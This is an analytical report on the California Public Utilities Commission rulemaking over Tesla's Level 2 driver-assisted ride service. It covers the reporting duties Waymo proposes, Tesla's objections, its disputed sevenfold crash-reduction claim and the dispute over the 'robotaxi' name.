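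The most likely explanation is that Tesla has prioritized other states. According to IT之家, Tesla's shareholder report for the fourth quarter of 2025 named Las Vegas, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as launches planned for the first half of 2026, while the Bay Area still required safety drivers. Tesla can already sell rides throughout the Bay Area under its TCP permit, whereas California's AV process would require it to start with free test rides. The first 50,000 miles would cost Tesla little, so the fact that it reported none between 2020 and 2025 looks more like a choice than an inability to meet the requirement.

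## The dispute over regulating driver-assisted rides

The CPUC opened Rulemaking 25-08-013 in August 2025 to update its rules for AV passenger service. Level 2 cars fall outside those rules, but the CPUC included them in the rulemaking because driver assistance was becoming more common and no CPUC rules covered how carriers' drivers should use it. Waymo has since argued that paid rides in Level 2 cars should carry some of the same duties as AV rides, including regular reports to the CPUC, and Tesla has opposed most of these proposals.

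In its draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking*, the CPUC asked seven questions about Level 2 rides. They covered to what extent carriers should allow the technology, what carriers should tell drivers and passengers, driver training, passenger consent, insurance, and risks to the public. None concerned data reporting, although the CPUC did ask what extra incident reports it should require for Level 3 cars. Waymo brought reporting into the Level 2 debate.

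### What each kind of carrier reports

The CPUC expanded its AV reporting rules in November 2024 with decision D.24-11-002. According to Tesla's November 2025 reply, companies with deployment authority file quarterly reports on the time and location of passenger trips, miles traveled, each car's identification number, environmental impact and wheelchair accessibility. They also list each incident's date, time, place, type of collision and any citation.

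All AV operators, including those in pilot programs, must report any collision within one day to both the CPUC and the federal regulator NHTSA, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

| | AV operator | Charter-party carrier using Level 2 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Trips and miles | Quarterly report to the CPUC | No equivalent report |
| Stoppages | Reported to the CPUC | No equivalent report |
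| Collisions | Any collision, to the CPUC and NHTSA within one day | To NHTSA, if the crash meets the federal criteria for Level 2 |
| Vehicles | Identification numbers in the quarterly report | List of cars filed with the CPUC; inspection records kept by the carrier |
| Other records | Open to CPUC inspection | Open to CPUC inspection |

A "stoppage event" is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which an AV cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were in the affected area during the San Francisco power failure of December 20, 2025, and that they had 1,593 stoppage events. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Tesla, which was not required to count stoppages, reported only that its cars had completed all their rides.

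However, AV data do not automatically become public. At a January 9 hearing, Waymo's lawyer claimed that the number of stopped cars was confidential, and Judge Robert Mason asked how it could be, according to the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* transcript (2026). Waymo released the number three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in its quarterly reports. It also cautioned that the total could include ordinary waits in traffic.

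In March 2026, the CPUC's Pat Tsen confirmed that Tesla's rides "are not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements", Electrek reported. Tsen added that, as she understood it, Tesla had no DMV permit. Tesla does have a DMV permit to test AVs with a driver, but the reporting requirements apply to companies in the CPUC's AV programs, and Tesla is in none of them.

### Waymo's proposals and Tesla's objections

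In October 2025, Waymo proposed that carriers using Level 2 cars file the same quarterly reports as companies with drivered deployment authority. Drivered deployment is the closest AV equivalent to Tesla's service, since both offer paid rides with a person at the wheel. Waymo has a commercial interest in the proposal, because it already files these reports and the change would add costs only for its competitors.

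Tesla argued in its November reply that the reports would confuse two different technologies and give the CPUC "voluminous data of little value". It said the CPUC could already request information about a particular trip and consult the federal reports on serious Level 2 crashes. Tesla also warned that the extra work might discourage carriers from using a technology that saves lives, and said it knew of no other state with such a rule.

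Tesla is right that the AV reports would fit its service poorly. It would rarely have a stoppage event to report, because the driver would take over long before two minutes had passed. A more useful report would give the miles driven with the software on and the number of times drivers had to intervene. But even the existing form would provide the service's total mileage and a fuller list of its collisions, both of which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. The CPUC can ask for these figures case by case, but it would first have to know which trips to ask about.

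Tesla's claim that the requirement would exceed the CPUC's "AV regulatory jurisdiction" is weaker. The CPUC also regulates Tesla as a charter-party carrier, and Baker's proposed decision quotes state law that lets the agency "supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier of passengers in the State". The CPUC might need to put the requirement in its carrier rules rather than its AV rules, but it seems to have the power to impose one.

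In January 2026, the CPUC asked the companies a second set of questions about Level 2, covering passenger notice and consent, service names, and whether small carriers should be exempt from filing a notice plan. It again did not ask about quarterly reports.

Waymo answered that carriers should notify riders and obtain their consent before any trip in a Level 2 car. The notice would list what the system can do and explain that the driver must monitor it continuously. Carriers would submit their plans to CPUC staff for approval.

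Tesla supports advance notice but opposes making drivers or carriers get passengers' consent before using the system. It pointed out that under the SAE standard, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to turn the system on and off. It also said that asking for consent could create confusion about liability, and that some passengers with disabilities or limited English might struggle to give it.

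The SAE argument works well against a rule that would make drivers ask for passengers' consent each time they switch the system on, but less well against Waymo's proposal, because a passenger could consent once before the trip and leave every later decision to the driver. Customers already agree to Tesla's terms of service when they sign up. But if a customer books a ride for three friends, the friends may never have seen the notice.

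Tesla said in November that it did not oppose reasonable rules on driver training, safety information and advance notice. It repeated this in February, but on the condition that the CPUC consider such rules "separately from this rulemaking". A separate proceeding could take a long time. Commissioner Matthew Baker noted at the January hearing that the CPUC's previous AV proceeding had lasted more than a dozen years, though he intended the current one to be much shorter.

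### Lyft and Uber

Lyft agrees with Tesla on the main point. In a passage Tesla quoted in February, Lyft said that Level 2 cars on ride-hailing platforms "should remain outside the scope of the CPUC AV programs" because state law does not class them as autonomous.

A reporting rule for every carrier whose drivers use Level 2 features could apply far beyond Tesla. Lyft's drivers bring their own cars, and many new cars have these features, so Lyft might have to find out which drivers had switched on a highway assistant during a ride. A rule limited to companies that make driver assistance a standard part of their service would avoid much of that burden, but none of the proposals Tesla quoted had that limit.

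Uber also wanted the CPUC to distinguish clearly between Level 2 cars and AVs, but it instead asked for rules on how carriers describe Level 2 rides, so that passengers would not mistake them for autonomous ones. Tesla opposed this proposal too.

### The claim of seven times fewer crashes

Tesla's safety argument relies largely on its claim, made to the CPUC in November and again in February, that a driver with FSD (Supervised) engaged is "seven times less likely to be involved in an accident". The figure comes from Tesla's own Vehicle Safety Report, and Tesla did not explain in either filing which crashes it counts or on what kinds of roads.

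According to figures Tesla had given the CPUC in October, drivers using Autopilot technology traveled about nine times as many miles per crash as the national average. Tesla took the national average from federal crash and traffic data for 2023, so it covers American drivers in general, not Tesla drivers who had the software off.

Critics say Tesla compares crashes over mostly highway miles with a national average for all roads, and counts only crashes that set off airbags or seatbelt tensioners, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*.

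The mix of roads can make one group of drivers look safer than another. Suppose, hypothetically, that cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times per million miles on city streets. A group that does 90% of its driving on highways would have 0.65 crashes per million miles, while a group that does 30% there would have 1.55. The first group would look more than twice as safe even if both drove identical cars with no driver assistance. Road mix alone might not explain a sevenfold gap, but the age of the cars and the habits of their drivers could also contribute.

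Tesla also cited research by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance industry body, which found fewer crashes and claims among cars with driver-assistance features. The five features it studied, including automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot warning, help a person who is driving. FSD (Supervised) does most of the driving while a person watches, and that person may pay less attention than someone who is steering. The research is therefore much weaker evidence that FSD improves safety than that automatic braking does, though it is good evidence for the latter.

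The sevenfold figure also comes from private owners' cars, so it may not apply to paid rides. Tesla expects a greater benefit per vehicle in commercial service because those cars cover more miles, but this assumes that the software reduces crashes by the same proportion there. Tesla trains and audits its paid drivers, which should help. But they may also supervise the software for hours at a time, and they stop often at the curb, where one passenger has opened a door into a cyclist's path.

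A fairer test would compare Tesla's rides with those of other professional drivers on the same Bay Area streets, using the same definition of a crash. Comparing Tesla's rides with and without FSD would be difficult because its drivers use FSD at some point on almost every ride.

Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) asked why Tesla would oppose reports that could prove its system safer. Tesla says the reports would be burdensome and add little. But Tesla is also asking the CPUC to rely on its safety record when deciding what to regulate, so the agency has good reason to want the underlying numbers.

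### Driverless in Texas, Level 2 in California

California defines an AV by what its technology can do, so Tesla's driverless cars in Texas and Florida raise the question of whether its Bay Area cars have the same ability and therefore legally count as AVs.

In its February filing, Tesla called its Austin operation "an autonomous rideshare service" and its California cars Level 2, but did not explain how the technology differs. Tsen also classified the California service as Level 2, and Electrek's account of the interview doesn't compare it with the Austin service. Neither the CPUC nor the DMV appears to have publicly explained the difference.

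Tesla has a plausible defense. A company judges whether a system can drive itself within a particular operational design domain, so a system ready for parts of Austin may not be ready for San Francisco. The Bay Area cars might also run a different version of the software or lack the remote support that a driverless service needs. On this view, a Tesla in the Bay Area still requires a human monitor, even if one in Texas does not.

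This defense becomes harder to sustain as Tesla's driverless service spreads. When Tsen spoke in March 2026, Tesla had been carrying passengers in Austin without a supervisor in the car for about two months. By November it did so in eight cities. If the same car with the same software could safely drive itself in the Bay Area, the Level 2 label would describe how Tesla chose to operate it rather than what it could do.

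The DMV would have the main say in whether Tesla's Bay Area cars are AVs, and it can look beyond the manufacturer's label. If it classed them as AVs, Tesla would have to stop charging for rides in them until it obtained deployment permits from both agencies, because its only AV permit covers testing with a driver and does not allow fares.

### The name "robotaxi"

Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 to bar companies from marketing Level 2 services as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". The proposal would affect Tesla, whose customers book their Bay Area rides through an app called Robotaxi.

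Tesla replied that the ban was unnecessary because California already prohibits misleading advertising. The DMV has a regulation on statements about autonomous technology and enforces a ban on false vehicle advertisements. Under other state laws, customers can sue over false advertising, which is also a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. Tesla also argued that naming rules would exceed the CPUC's authority over AVs.

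Electrek objected that Tesla wants regulators to treat the service as Level 2 but keeps a name that suggests it is autonomous. The two are legally compatible, since a misleading name does not change what a car can do. But the name could mislead riders about who is responsible for driving. The notice in Tesla's app reduces that risk for customers who read it.

A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had violated the state's false advertising laws, Electrek reported. The ruling, in a case the DMV had brought, did not decide whether Tesla may call a ride service with human drivers a "robotaxi".

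The case bears on the service because Tesla tells riders that the car will use "FSD (Supervised)", and FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", one of the two names in the case. The word "Supervised" makes the notice clearer, but it would be clearer still if it plainly stated that a human must watch the road throughout the trip, as Waymo's proposed notice would.

Tesla can cite the case as proof that existing law works against misleading names. Waymo can reply that a rule adopted in advance would protect riders sooner than a lawsuit over advertising the public has already seen.

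### Where the rulemaking stands

The proposed decision that Baker issued on September 4, 2026, does not address Level 2 rides or give a date for taking them up. It deals with the administration of AV permits: exemptions from carrier rules, reinstatement after a suspension, disclosure of operating areas, airports, and new vehicle designs. It leaves one more issue from the proceeding's first track, unaccompanied minors in AVs, for a later decision. The rulemaking would remain open, so the CPUC could still return to Level 2 rides.

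If the commissioners adopt the proposal, companies with drivered deployment authority would have to publish a map of where their AVs can operate, along with the hours, road types, weather and speeds. Tesla would not have to do so for its Level 2 service, so the difference in disclosure between the two kinds of service would grow.

At the January hearing, Baker said he wanted data that would help the CPUC protect passengers without "unduly burdening" companies or its own staff. Waymo and Tesla could each claim that their position meets this standard. A short report on mileage, collisions and driver interventions might come closest, but the CPUC has not proposed one.

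The legislature has also considered SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese that would regulate AV services' remote assistants, emergency procedures and data management. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis prepared for an April 7 hearing, describes these as duties for AV operators and autonomous passenger vehicles, so the version analyzed would probably not have covered Tesla's Bay Area service.
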